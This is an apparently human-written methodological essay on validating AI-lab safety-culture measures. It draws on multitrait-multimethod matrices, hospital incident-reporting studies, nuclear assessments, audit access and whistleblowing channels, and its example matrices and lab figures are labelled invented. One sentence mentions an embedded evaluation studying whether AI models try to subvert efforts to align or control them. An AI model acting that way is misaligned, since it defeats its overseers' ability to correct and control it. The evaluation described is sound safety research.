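Even when staff understand a survey and answer it honestly, part of the score may come from the questionnaire itself. Researchers can find out how much by measuring the same attribute in a different way. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) shows how to compare the results using a table of correlations among several attributes, each measured by several methods. Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* presents this as the practical procedure that the nomological network had lacked.

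Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a combination of an attribute and a method. Scores on a safety culture questionnaire reflect both what staff think about safety and how they tend to fill in questionnaires. A researcher therefore needs evidence of convergent validity (different methods of measuring the same attribute agree) and discriminant validity (the measure is distinct from measures of other attributes).

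### How to read the matrix

Suppose a lab measures safety culture, engagement (enthusiasm for the company and the work) and trust in leadership in sixty teams. It measures each with a survey, an interviewer's rating and a behavioural record. The records might be the share of known safety problems that the team itself raised (for safety culture), the share of staff who volunteer for optional projects (for engagement) and the share of critical questions to leaders that staff sign with their names (for trust). All figures in both matrices are invented.

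**Matrix A: results that support the measure**

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Survey: safety culture | (.88) | | | | | | | | |
| 2 Survey: engagement | .28 | (.90) | | | | | | | |
| 3 Survey: trust | .33 | .38 | (.87) | | | | | | |
| 4 Interview: safety culture | **.52** | .17 | .22 | (.75) | | | | | |
| 5 Interview: engagement | .15 | **.55** | .27 | .25 | (.72) | | | | |
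| 6 Interview: trust | .20 | .25 | **.50** | .29 | .35 | (.74) | | | |
| 7 Record: safety culture | **.44** | .12 | .17 | **.42** | .11 | .15 | (.60) | | |
| 8 Record: engagement | .13 | **.46** | .22 | .10 | **.43** | .20 | .14 | (.65) | |
| 9 Record: trust | .18 | .21 | **.43** | .16 | .19 | **.40** | .16 | .20 | (.55) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. Bold figures are correlations between two methods of measuring the same attribute. Campbell and Fiske gave four rules for reading such a table:

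1. The bold figures should be clearly above zero, and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each should be higher than the figures in its row and column that involve a different attribute and a different method.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different attributes measured by the same method.
4. The attributes should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods are used.

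Matrix A satisfies all four. Its lowest bold correlation is 0.40. The highest correlation between measures that share neither attribute nor method is 0.27, and the highest between measures that share only a method is 0.38. Trust and engagement are always the most closely related pair, and safety culture and engagement are always the least.

**Matrix B: results that show only shared method**

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
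|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Survey: safety culture | (.88) | | | | | | | | |
| 2 Survey: engagement | .68 | (.90) | | | | | | | |
| 3 Survey: trust | .71 | .66 | (.87) | | | | | | |
| 4 Interview: safety culture | **.34** | .33 | .36 | (.75) | | | | | |
| 5 Interview: engagement | .35 | **.32** | .34 | .58 | (.72) | | | | |
| 6 Interview: trust | .32 | .36 | **.33** | .61 | .55 | (.74) | | | |
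| 7 Record: safety culture | **.04** | .06 | .02 | **.05** | .03 | .07 | (.60) | | |
| 8 Record: engagement | .07 | **.05** | .03 | .02 | **.06** | .04 | .08 | (.65) | |
| 9 Record: trust | .03 | .02 | **.06** | .06 | .05 | **.03** | .05 | .09 | (.55) |

The survey is just as reliable in matrix B, and its safety culture scores correlate 0.34 with the interview ratings of safety culture, which is statistically significant with sixty teams. However, they correlate 0.35 with interview ratings of *engagement*, so the first correlation doesn't show that the survey measures safety culture in particular. Teams that speak well of the company do so on every subject, in both surveys and interviews, and their answers are unrelated to their recorded behaviour.

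Schimmack's three-method formula would have missed the problem. Applied to the bold figures for safety culture in matrix B, it gives 0.34 × 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.27, or 27 per cent valid variance. The formula assumes that the methods are independent, and the other attributes in the matrix show that they are not.

Matrices from real studies tend to look more like B. In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive correlated between 0.63 and 0.78 with one another, but only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same traits. Another study compared officers' ratings of their own leadership with their subordinates' ratings. Only one of eleven variables passed the second rule, and none passed the third.

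Campbell and Fiske found their best results among 124 first-year clinical psychology students who had lived with their teammates for six days. Students' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated at 0.46 with their teammates' ratings of them. The values for safety culture in matrix A, from 0.42 to 0.52, are therefore about as good as a lab could expect.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the original rules use raw correlations, which measurement error distorts, and include no significance tests. This is a serious limitation with sixty teams. The correlation of 0.44 between survey and record in matrix A has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.21 to 0.62, so the difference between it and the correlation of 0.33 between safety culture and trust within the survey could be due to chance. The overall pattern of correlations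 is better evidence than any single comparison.

### An intensive care unit

*Exploring Safety Culture in the ICU of a Large Acute Teaching Hospital* (Liston, O'Connor and Ward, 2023) compared three sources of evidence about a 26-bed unit in Ireland in early 2022. Staff completed a standard American survey of patient safety culture. Two trained reviewers searched patients' records for signs of harm, and a consultant checked their findings. The third source was the incident reports that staff had filed.

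| Source | Coverage | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 101 of 216 staff | 98% rated patient safety good or better |
| Record review | 10 patients, chosen at random from a two-week period | 16 adverse events, affecting 8 of the 10 patients |
| Incident reports | Reports filed in February 2022 | 11 events, none of them among the 16 |

The lack of overlap is partly expected, because the unit had 123 admissions that month and most of the reported events probably concerned patients outside the sample of ten. But staff had reported none of the 16 events in the sample, which is more informative. If those events were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of events that staff report would run from zero to about 21 per cent. The true range is wider, because several events happened to the same patients. Nearly all the events caused no more than temporary harm, which may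 be why nobody reported them.

This was visible in the answers to the survey's specific questions but not in its general rating. Only 45 per cent of respondents said staff usually report a mistake caught before it reaches the patient, and 48 per cent had filed no report in the past year. Only 49 per cent said colleagues usually speak up when someone senior does something unsafe. One nurse wrote of avoiding reports after being blamed for filing too many.

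The survey's results therefore conflicted with each other as much as with the other sources. The general safety rating was probably the weak part, because 91 per cent of respondents in the international database that Liston and colleagues used for comparison also rated safety positively. The nuclear survey's items on personal responsibility have the same weakness.

Liston and colleagues found another mismatch, which seems to come from how the reports were counted. They estimated that staff filed about one report every four days based on the survey, but nearly one a day based on the reporting system. The survey estimate covers only the 101 people who responded, and would be about one report every two days if their colleagues reported as often. The reporting-system estimate treats the 11 reports as two weeks' worth, but according to the study's description of its methods, they cover all of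 February, which makes one every two and a half days. On those figures, the two sources roughly agree.

A study of one unit can't produce a multitrait-multimethod matrix, because correlations require many units. Units with worse answers about reporting may also miss more events, but Liston and colleagues studied only one unit, so they couldn't test this. Their study shows how to cross-check a culture survey and gives some reason to trust the survey's specific questions over its general one.

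### Mixed-method assessments in the nuclear sector

Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) studied many more organizations in *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry about Safety Culture*. Between 2012 and 2017 they carried out 23 assessments at American organizations that ran reactors, processed nuclear material or cleaned up contaminated sites. The 30,000 in the title is roughly the total workforce, 32,454. Of these, 21,059 completed a survey, 1,022 took part in focus groups and 140 managers gave individual interviews.

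The survey had 39 statements about ten traits of a healthy safety culture, such as a questioning attitude and respect at work. Its alpha was 0.968, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.44. Factor analysis produced three factors instead of ten. One covered leaders' behaviour, their decisions and the systems they had put in place, and it accounted for 75 per cent of the items' shared variance. Personal accountability accounted for 14 per cent and communication for 6 per cent.

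Miller and colleagues concluded from a factor analysis that leadership is the dominant factor in determining safety culture, but this method can't show that. As in Morrow and colleagues' survey, every statement was worded favourably, so respondents' general goodwill towards management could have produced much of the dominant factor.

The workers' comments that Miller and colleagues quote make this explanation more plausible, because they are mostly about respect. One worker complained of a manager who told unhappy staff that McDonald's was hiring. Miller and colleagues explain the results with a model of employee fulfilment in which people want recognition, respect, stability, fairness and a chance to make a difference. That model could explain engagement at a bank equally well. Like Morrow and colleagues, they reported no separate measure of engagement.

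The assessors found that managers almost always had a more favourable view of safety culture than the people they managed. The assessors interviewed managers one at a time and met other workers in focus groups, so if the interviews were more favourable than the focus groups, the cause could be the managers' rank or the privacy of the interview. A lab that surveyed its engineers and interviewed its executives would have the same problem.

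The assessors sorted comments from the interviews and focus groups under the same ten traits as the survey. They could therefore have scored each organization on each trait by each method and built a full matrix of correlations, but they published none. Even with 23 organizations, the correlations would have been imprecise, since an observed value of 0.40 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.70. The assessments provide good evidence that managers and workers see safety differently, but little evidence on whether the methods agree.

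### What disagreement can mean

If a lab's survey and its records rank the teams quite differently, the reason may be low reliability, especially if the records cover rare events. If both measures are reliable enough to rule this out, the disagreement needs another explanation.

When two methods disagree, one possible explanation is that one of them does not measure safety culture at all. A third method can help to identify which one. If interview ratings agree with the records but not with the survey, the problem is probably in the survey, perhaps because staff were afraid to answer it honestly. The agreement counts only if the methods are independent. *When technology is not enough* (2025), a study of cybersecurity culture at an industrial company, ran its survey first and then used interviews to find out why the patterns in the answers had occurred. That is a sensible way to understand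 a result, but an interviewer who already knows which teams scored badly may look for reasons, so the interview ratings can't serve as an independent check on the survey.

Each method may also measure a different layer of culture. Staff might sincerely say in a survey that safety comes first, reveal in interviews that nobody would consider delaying a flagship model, and then launch on time with a test unfinished. All three results would be accurate. Marsh and colleagues similarly argue that differences between methods can be meaningful, and that researchers shouldn't automatically treat them as error.

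This explanation, like any adjustment to a nomological network, is testable only if the researcher says beforehand what each layer should predict. For example, survey scores might predict who raises small problems in an ordinary week, and interview ratings might predict what a team does when a rival is about to launch. If neither prediction holds, the researcher is only using the layers to explain away disagreement between the methods.

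Surveys, interviews and behavioural records may also disagree because there is no single construct for them to measure. Campbell and Fiske describe a study in which attitudes towards fathers and towards bosses correlated 0.64 when both were measured by interview. Someone with only the interviews might have concluded that people have a general attitude to authority. But attitudes towards the boss measured by interview correlated −0.10 with the same attitudes measured by checklist, which removed the evidence for a general attitude.

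Safety culture at a lab could consist of separate traits that don't vary together. For example, teams that raise many concerns might be no more willing than others to postpone a launch, even when researchers measure both traits well. The lab should then report two scores instead of averaging them into a single measure of safety culture.

### The ethnographers' objection

Ethnographers study a group by spending a long time with it, and many of them doubt that any set of scores can capture a culture. In their best-known case, the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger with a flaw that some people there already knew about. Kroll and colleagues recount that Vaughan called the process the "normalization of deviance", in which warning signs gradually come to seem acceptable because of an organization's budget, its politics and the way it works.

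Surveys, interviews and behavioural records can all miss a warning sign that people have come to see as normal. Those people will sincerely say in both surveys and interviews that safety comes first, and the records will look clean because nobody has recorded an exception. The three methods would then give the same wrong result. A high correlation between the methods across many teams would not rule this out for any one team.

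Kroll and colleagues add that safety emerges from the interactions among people, incentives and technology, so it may be absent even when every component looks sound. They also warn that organizations can carry out risk management as an end in itself. A safety review that changes no decisions can look the same in a log as one that does, though someone who attended would probably notice the difference.

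Defenders of measurement can reply that an ethnographer's judgement needs checking too. If two ethnographers spent six months at the same lab and reached opposite conclusions, a reader could not tell which was right without comparing them with other evidence. Vaughan, like other accident investigators, also knew the outcome before starting her research. One observer can follow only a few teams, while a board overseeing sixty has to decide where to look first.

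Researchers can also use ethnography and surveys to check each other. Before seeing any scores, an ethnographer could rank the ten teams they knew best by safety culture, and researchers could compare the ranking with the survey results. Where the two disagreed, researchers might find the reason in the ethnographer's notes, along with a better question for the next survey. The objection defeats the claim that a score *is* the culture, or that a high score means all is well, but not the more modest claim that teams with low scores are more likely to have a problem.

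### Access to AI labs

A lab can survey its own staff whenever it likes, but outsiders need permission to use nearly everything except published documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed that independent auditors should examine whole companies, including their safety culture, and not just individual models. It noted that existing outside assessments focused comparatively little on culture.

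Their proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and interview a few key staff. At the second, they spend months at the company, interview people across several functions and compare written policy with what happens in practice. A safety culture assessment across functions appears by name only at the third level. That level involves several years of access, and they thought it might be feasible in early 2027 at best. The fourth level is designed to detect deliberate deception.

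| Method | What it could draw on at a lab | Who could get access |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Anonymous answers from all staff | The lab, or an outside body that it invites |
| Interviews | Staff in research, security, policy and product; executives; board members | Auditors, with a wider choice of people from the second level up |
| Behavioural records | Release checklists, escalation logs, decision records, computing allocations | Auditors from the second level up |
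| Observation | Meetings, walkthroughs of a process, casual conversations | Auditors or researchers who work on site |

Brundage and colleagues' long list of information that companies could provide includes interviews, meetings and casual conversations, but no staff survey. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only xAI's framework mentions surveying employees, and the passage the paper quotes is about employees' forecasts of AI progress.

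*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) includes questionnaires and recommends giving evaluators access to systems, staff and documents comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. Evaluators could then check staff's statements against the logs. But the recommended minimum scope covers the monitoring of AI agents, restrictions on those agents and the alignment of models. An assessment of that scope would cover culture only indirectly, for example through records of how quickly staff reviewed a warning.

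Access has widened since then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has begun to give a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. One of the four assessors, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo's four research areas all concern the conduct of models rather than staff.

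METR's first on-site assessment at Anthropic, in March 2026, involved one person for three weeks. A culture study would need a different plan, because three 45-minute interviews in each of sixty teams would take 135 hours, more than three working weeks for one interviewer, before anyone rated an answer. Six people could easily do the interviews in four months, if the company agreed to them.

The auditors should choose whom to interview, as Miller and colleagues did, because a lab could otherwise pick its most contented employees. Different people should handle the survey, the interviews and the records, and nobody should see the other results before finishing their own ratings. If they did, an overall impression of a team could affect all three scores and make them agree regardless of what the team is like.

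A lab might also allow interviews but withhold its launch records. Apollo has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, so readers could at least learn of such a restriction. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

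## Reporting of safety concerns: hospital incident reports and AI lab channels

Engineers' reports of safety problems are dated records that a lab can count without asking anyone's opinion, so the counts could help check the results of a culture survey. They are hard to interpret because they can depend on both how many hazards a team has and how willing its staff are to report them. A team with no reports, for example, may be careful or afraid to speak up. Most of the evidence on how to distinguish these explanations comes from hospitals, where staff have filed incident reports for decades.

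### Better hospital units with more errors

Amy Edmondson expected hospital units with better teamwork to make fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes her 1996 paper, which covered eight units chosen at random from two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists (55 per cent) completed a survey about their unit.

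The units with better survey scores had more errors. Error rates correlated 0.74 with ratings of the nurse manager's coaching, 0.74 with the quality of relationships in the unit and 0.76 with ratings of the unit's performance. Edmondson checked whether the higher-scoring units had sicker patients, but adjusting for this made the relation slightly stronger. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Intelligent Failure that Led to the Discovery of Psychological Safety*, an extract from a later book, Edmondson recalls wondering whether good teams "don't make more mistakes" but "report more".

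Separating the errors by how investigators found them gave some support to this idea. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated 0.79 with coaching, while errors also found in the charts correlated only 0.31. Unpreventable harmful drug reactions, which nobody had a reason to hide, showed no relation to the survey scores. Edmondson also hired an assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey scores. The assistant watched each unit for several days and ranked all eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place.

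But with only eight units, chance could explain the gap between the correlations of 0.79 and 0.31. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 0.19 to 0.96 and from about −0.50 to 0.83, respectively. The book extract also cites as support a survey item on whether mistakes are held against people, but the item's correlation of 0.44 with error rates was not significant. The blind ranking is probably the best evidence, because the assistant had no stake in the result. Edmondson acknowledged that the data could not separate actual errors from detected ones. The study gives good reason to distrust a raw error count, but it does not show whether units that discuss mistakes freely make fewer of them.

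### Incident reports across England

*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed reports from 148 acute hospital trusts, the bodies that run England's public hospitals. Staff at these trusts filed 399,751 reports in 2011, and the median trust had 5.87 per 100 admissions. Regulators were already using these reporting rates to judge how safe each hospital was. The study correlated the rates with patient outcomes and with the results of a national survey that a median of 399 staff per trust had answered. An asterisk marks correlations significant at the 5 per cent level.

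| Characteristic of the trust | Correlation with reporting rate |
|---|---|
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26* |
| Staff say the trust tells them about incidents | 0.23* |
| Staff say they hear what changed after a report | 0.20* |
| Staff say they reported an incident in the past month | 0.18* |
| Staff say the trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18* |
| Staff say they saw an incident in the past month | 0.09 |
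| Patients' ratings of their care | 0.09 |
| Death rate, adjusted for the patients' condition | −0.01 |

Reporting rates were therefore correlated with how free staff felt to report, but not detectably with how many incidents they saw or how many patients died. Howell and colleagues concluded that regulators should not use the rates to assess hospital safety. The rates are also a weak measure of culture, because the correlation of 0.26 with how free staff felt to report accounts for only 7 per cent of the variance. The confidence interval for that correlation (about 0.10 to 0.40) also overlaps with the interval for incidents seen (about −0.07 to 0.25).

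The correlation of 0.18 is perhaps the most worrying, because it means that what staff say they reported hardly agrees with what the national system recorded. Unlike the staff measure, which counts people, the national system counts forms, so a few diligent reporters could raise a trust's rate while most of their colleagues file nothing.

Edmondson's correlations were much larger, perhaps partly because of luck in a small sample. They may also have been larger because Edmondson compared individual units, while a trust's average combines many wards that may differ greatly.

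Changes in report counts over time are just as hard to interpret. English hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, when the system was new, and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013. No one thinks hospitals had become more than ten times as dangerous. A lab that opens a new reporting channel should also expect reports to increase, even if its hazards do not.

### Two labs with the same rate

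Three things determine how many reports a team files:

reports = hazards × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

A better safety culture should lower the first factor and raise the other two, so the raw number of reports may not change. The same applies to the incident counts that AI companies publish.

Here are two invented labs:

| Per 1,000 experiments | Lab North | Lab South |
|---|---|---|
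| Hazards | 50 | 200 |
| Chance that someone notices a hazard | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that a noticed hazard leads to a report | 75% | 30% |
| Reports | 30 | 30 |
| Hazards that nobody reports | 20 | 170 |

A board that saw only the reports would think the labs equally safe.

Hospital staff who file many incident reports seem both to feel freer to speak and to see more that is wrong. El-Jardali, Dimassi and colleagues (2011), in *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals*, surveyed 6,807 people at 68 Lebanese hospitals. Those who had filed more than five reports in a year rated the openness of communication at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 among those who had filed none. But they rated handoffs of patients between staff lower, at 3.19 compared with 3.40. The differences are small, and all the answers come from the same questionnaire. Even so, an overall culture score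 would average the two ratings, and the opposite differences would partly cancel.

A person's job affected reporting far more. About 30 per cent of quality and safety officers had filed more than five reports, compared with 6 per cent of nurses. People who test models for dangerous capabilities presumably report more problems than people who build the billing system, so a lab should compare teams that do similar work.

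### Evidence that separates the labs

Lab North and Lab South differ in other ways that a company could measure:

| | Lab North | Lab South |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses among the reports | 24 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Reports signed with a name | 27 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Median time to resolution | 9 days | 60 days |
| Noticed problems that staff say they kept quiet about | 25% | 70% |
| Planted problems that staff reported | 24 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

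A near miss is a mistake that somebody catches before it does any harm. Suppose staff at each of two labs notice 100 problems, of which 80 are near misses and 20 had consequences. Staff at Lab North report 75 per cent of each kind, so near misses make up 80 per cent of their reports. Staff at Lab South report 90 per cent of the problems that had consequences, which are hard to hide, but only 15 per cent of the near misses. They file 18 reports of problems that had consequences and 12 of near misses, so near misses make up only 40 per cent of their reports. A low share of near misses is therefore a warning sign of underreporting, though the share also depends on the work. Howell and colleagues found that the odds of an incident being harmless were about three times as high for reports from hospital pharmacies, where staff check prescriptions before anyone takes the drugs.

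Signed reports suggest that people do not expect to be harmed by reporting. But if a lab advertises a good anonymous channel, the share of signed reports may fall even if nobody has become more afraid. Tracking the share over time while the channels stay the same would be more informative.

Time to resolution matters because people stop reporting when nothing happens, and the English trusts whose staff heard about changes had slightly higher reporting rates. A lab has to include open reports when it calculates the median time, or the result will leave out its worst backlog. It should also check a sample of closed cases, since a manager can close a report without fixing anything.

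A silence survey asks staff how many problems they noticed in the past six months and how many they raised. These answers can be used to estimate how likely staff are to report a problem they notice, which the number of reports alone does not show. The survey misses problems that nobody noticed, and fear of being identified affects the answers, as in any survey.

The most direct test is to plant harmless problems and see who reports them. (Many companies already do this with fake phishing emails.) A lab might leave a test environment open to the internet with nothing valuable inside, or mark a safety test as complete when its log is empty. The share that staff report is an estimate of the chance of noticing multiplied by the chance of reporting, so the lab can work backwards to the number of real near misses:

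near misses = near misses reported / share of planted problems reported

Lab North: 24 / (24/40) = 40
Lab South: 12 / (3/40) = 160

Forty planted problems are enough to tell these two labs apart, but not to measure either precisely. If the counts of real reports are exact, the 95 per cent range is about 33 to 54 near misses for Lab North and about 60 to 470 for Lab South.

The formula assumes that planted problems are as easy to notice as real ones and as awkward to report. The second assumption is doubtful, because staff can report an empty log without accusing a colleague, whereas reporting a real problem may threaten a manager's favourite project. If planted problems are easier to report, the method overestimates how willing staff are to report real ones and underestimates the number of hazards. The lab should tell staff in advance that it sometimes plants problems, because people who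 feel tricked may stop cooperating. It must also remove each planted problem before it can affect a launch.

A review of logs avoids the deception. Someone outside the team reads a random sample of transcripts, test results and code changes, lists the problems, and checks which ones the team had already reported. Edmondson's investigators used patients' charts in much the same way, and Anthropic's search of its own test records in July 2026 resembled this kind of review. But a review can only find problems that leave a trace in the logs.

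### What OpenAI's reporting policy would record

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", which it defines as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include gaps in the launch process and failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework. Staff can report such a concern to the Compliance team or through the Integrity Line, which lets them exchange messages with Compliance anonymously. Compliance tracks each concern, consults experts and may pass it to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or a board committee.

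OpenAI should therefore be able to calculate how many concerns staff escalated, how many were anonymous and how long each review took. Review times need careful interpretation because the policy aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but sets no such targets for AI safety concerns. Intentional violations of OpenAI's AI safety policies count as misconduct, so whether the targets apply to a report of a broken safety rule could depend on whether someone broke it on purpose.

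The policy also steers AI safety concerns towards normal business channels first, such as discussions during research and launches. That is sensible, because the people in those discussions know the most about the problem. But it means that the formal channels mostly receive what ordinary discussion failed to settle:

formal reports = concerns raised × share that discussion does not settle

Suppose staff on one team raise 40 concerns in meetings, settle 38 of them there, and report the other 2 to Compliance. Staff on another team raise 10, settle 2, and report 8. The first team has the better safety culture but a quarter as many formal reports, so a lab that counted only formal reports could rank the teams wrongly. To avoid this error, the lab would also need to record concerns that staff raise in launch reviews and design documents.

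The outcome of a review is also hard to score. Compliance may conclude that the right people made the decision with enough information, and OpenAI warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction. A closed case could mean that the company fixed a flaw or that it confirmed its original plan. Readers would learn more from a published count of cases in which a concern changed a decision than from the number of cases closed.

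### Channels at other companies

Little public information is available about other labs. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI was the only major AI company with a published whistleblowing policy and that Anthropic was about to publish one. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered questions about whether they would do the same. Karl Koch, founder of the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, wants companies to also publish how often staff use the reporting channels and what happens as a result. OpenAI had not committed to this.

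Koch also told Transformer that an AI company he declined to name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for such policies. Staff at that company who heard of the letter might well have become more cautious about using an internal channel. The effect of limits on public speech is less clear. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind employees in London are frustrated by legally binding restrictions on what they may say. A company could restrict public statements and still handle internal concerns well, so a culture measure should treat the two separately.

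### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), approved by the governor on September 29, 2025, requires the largest developers to have an internal reporting channel. According to the official digest reproduced by Plural Policy, a large frontier developer must let covered employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Employees can use the same process to report violations of the act's transparency rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* adds that companies must give periodic updates on how they are handling a disclosure, and defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

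Employees can also report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority over them at the company, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. Employers must send staff written notice of their rights every year and ask them to acknowledge it.

Reports under SB 53 would be a poor measure of everyday safety culture. The law's threshold of catastrophic risk excludes most near misses, so there would be too few reports to compare teams. Coverage is also uneven because the law applies only to people whose employment contracts are under California law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. That would normally exclude staff in London. Transformer notes that the law defines employees more narrowly than SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

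The yearly notice about legal rights could also help show whether staff have been withholding reports, because it does not create hazards or make them easier to see. If reports of all kinds rise in the month after the notice, the most likely explanation is that some people had been keeping quiet, either from fear or because they did not know where to report. A lab could compare the rise across teams and stagger the notices so that a busy launch month does not distort the result.

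### Asking staff about silence

AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey for employees of six frontier developers: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It has a five-minute core and an optional ten-minute extension. The questions cover what concerns staff know they could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels exist. These factors directly affect how likely staff are to report a concern, since they cannot use a channel they don't know about.

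An open, anonymous survey has to establish that its respondents really work at the labs. AIWI describes four checks:

- It recruits through particular routes that give a first indication of who the respondents are and where they work.
- It watches for odd patterns in how people move through and complete the survey.
- It asks trivial questions that only someone inside one of these companies should be able to answer.
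- It scans the finished data for conflicting answers that suggest bad faith.

The checks should stop casual impostors, but a former employee could probably pass them. They might also put off real employees. AIWI promises not to collect metadata, yet says it monitors "metadata on survey completion". It may mean something harmless, but a nervous employee who reads both statements might close the page.

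Removing conflicting answers could also remove honest people. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Tamme and colleagues, 2026) describes a consulting firm where staff filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20 to 41 per cent of 44 sessions, someone who had given a favourable rating went on to voice a substantive concern about the same themes. The range depends on how high a rating has to be to count as favourable. Many of them softened what they said even then. If AI lab staff behave similarly, contradictions between good ratings and later complaints are among the things a silence survey should look for.

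In June 2026 AIWI's survey page was still inviting responses and promised a report, but gave no results. The results could not validate a culture measure by themselves. Respondents choose to take part, and people with a grievance may be more likely than contented colleagues to answer a whistleblowing group. Respondents also need not name their employer, and AIWI does not intend to compare companies. But the results might show which barriers staff mention most, and a lab could then ask its own staff about them in a survey.

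In October, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82 per cent of AI workers had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. The figure comes from Movchan Agency, a public relations firm. "AI workers" could include anyone who adds a chatbot to a shopping website. Without knowing how many people answered, how the agency found them and whether any of them worked at a frontier developer, readers cannot treat the figure as evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

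The question's wording would be a problem even with a perfect sample. It covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who once ignored an exaggerated sales claim would count as having stayed silent. It also asked about any past occasion, and most people will eventually stay silent about something. If workers had stayed silent an average of 1.7 times in total, and those occasions were spread among them at random, 82 per cent would have done so at least once and about 51 per cent more than once. Mousicos gives 54 per cent for more than once. The results are therefore what one would expect if people kept quiet once or twice in a job, and they don't measure how many concerns the same people raised.

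*A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) found that Movchan had pitched stories to journalists through invented publicists, some with AI-generated faces. This does not show that the survey is false, but it is some reason not to take the agency's methods on trust.

### Which pattern would count

A lab could test its culture survey against the reporting of safety concerns by stating these predictions before looking at the data. The predictions compare teams that do similar work.

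| Evidence | Supports the survey | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Log review | High-scoring teams had already reported a larger share of the problems found | The share is the same or smaller |
| Planted problems | High-scoring teams report more of them | They report no more than low-scoring teams |
| Near misses | They make up a larger share of high-scoring teams' reports | They make up a smaller share |
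| Silence | Staff on high-scoring teams keep quiet about fewer of the problems they notice | They keep quiet about as many or more |
| Time to resolution | High-scoring teams settle problems of equal severity sooner | They take as long or longer |
| Raw number of reports | No prediction | No prediction |

The log review and the planted problems deserve the most weight, because neither depends on what people say in a questionnaire. Agreement between the culture survey and the silence survey is weaker evidence, since a cheerful or frightened team may give favourable answers to both. The near-miss and resolution figures are easy to manipulate. For example, a lab that rewards teams for reporting will soon receive many reports of trivial near misses.

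The worst result for the survey would be high-scoring teams that file few reports and do poorly on planted problems. Their staff may be contented, loyal or afraid, but they are not catching and raising problems, which is a large part of what a good safety culture is supposed to achieve. If high-scoring teams did well on planted problems but log reviewers found more hazards in their work, the survey would be measuring only the openness part of safety culture.

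A single lab with sixty teams could test this by planting two problems in each of the twenty teams with the highest scores and each of the twenty with the lowest. If the true reporting shares were 60 and 30 per cent, those 80 problems would give about a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat less if the two results from each team tend to be alike. A true difference of only 10 points would probably go undetected, so a null result would rule out a large difference between the groups but not a small one.

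## Groups that should differ: a nuclear scale that failed and comparisons among AI teams

In a known-groups test, researchers choose groups that should differ in theory, predict which will score higher on the survey, and check whether it does. This reverses the order used when planting problems, where researchers start with high- and low-scoring teams and look for a difference in conduct. An AI lab can run a known-groups test easily because it already knows who does which job. At least one safety culture scale has failed such a test.

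### Churchgoers and the size of a difference

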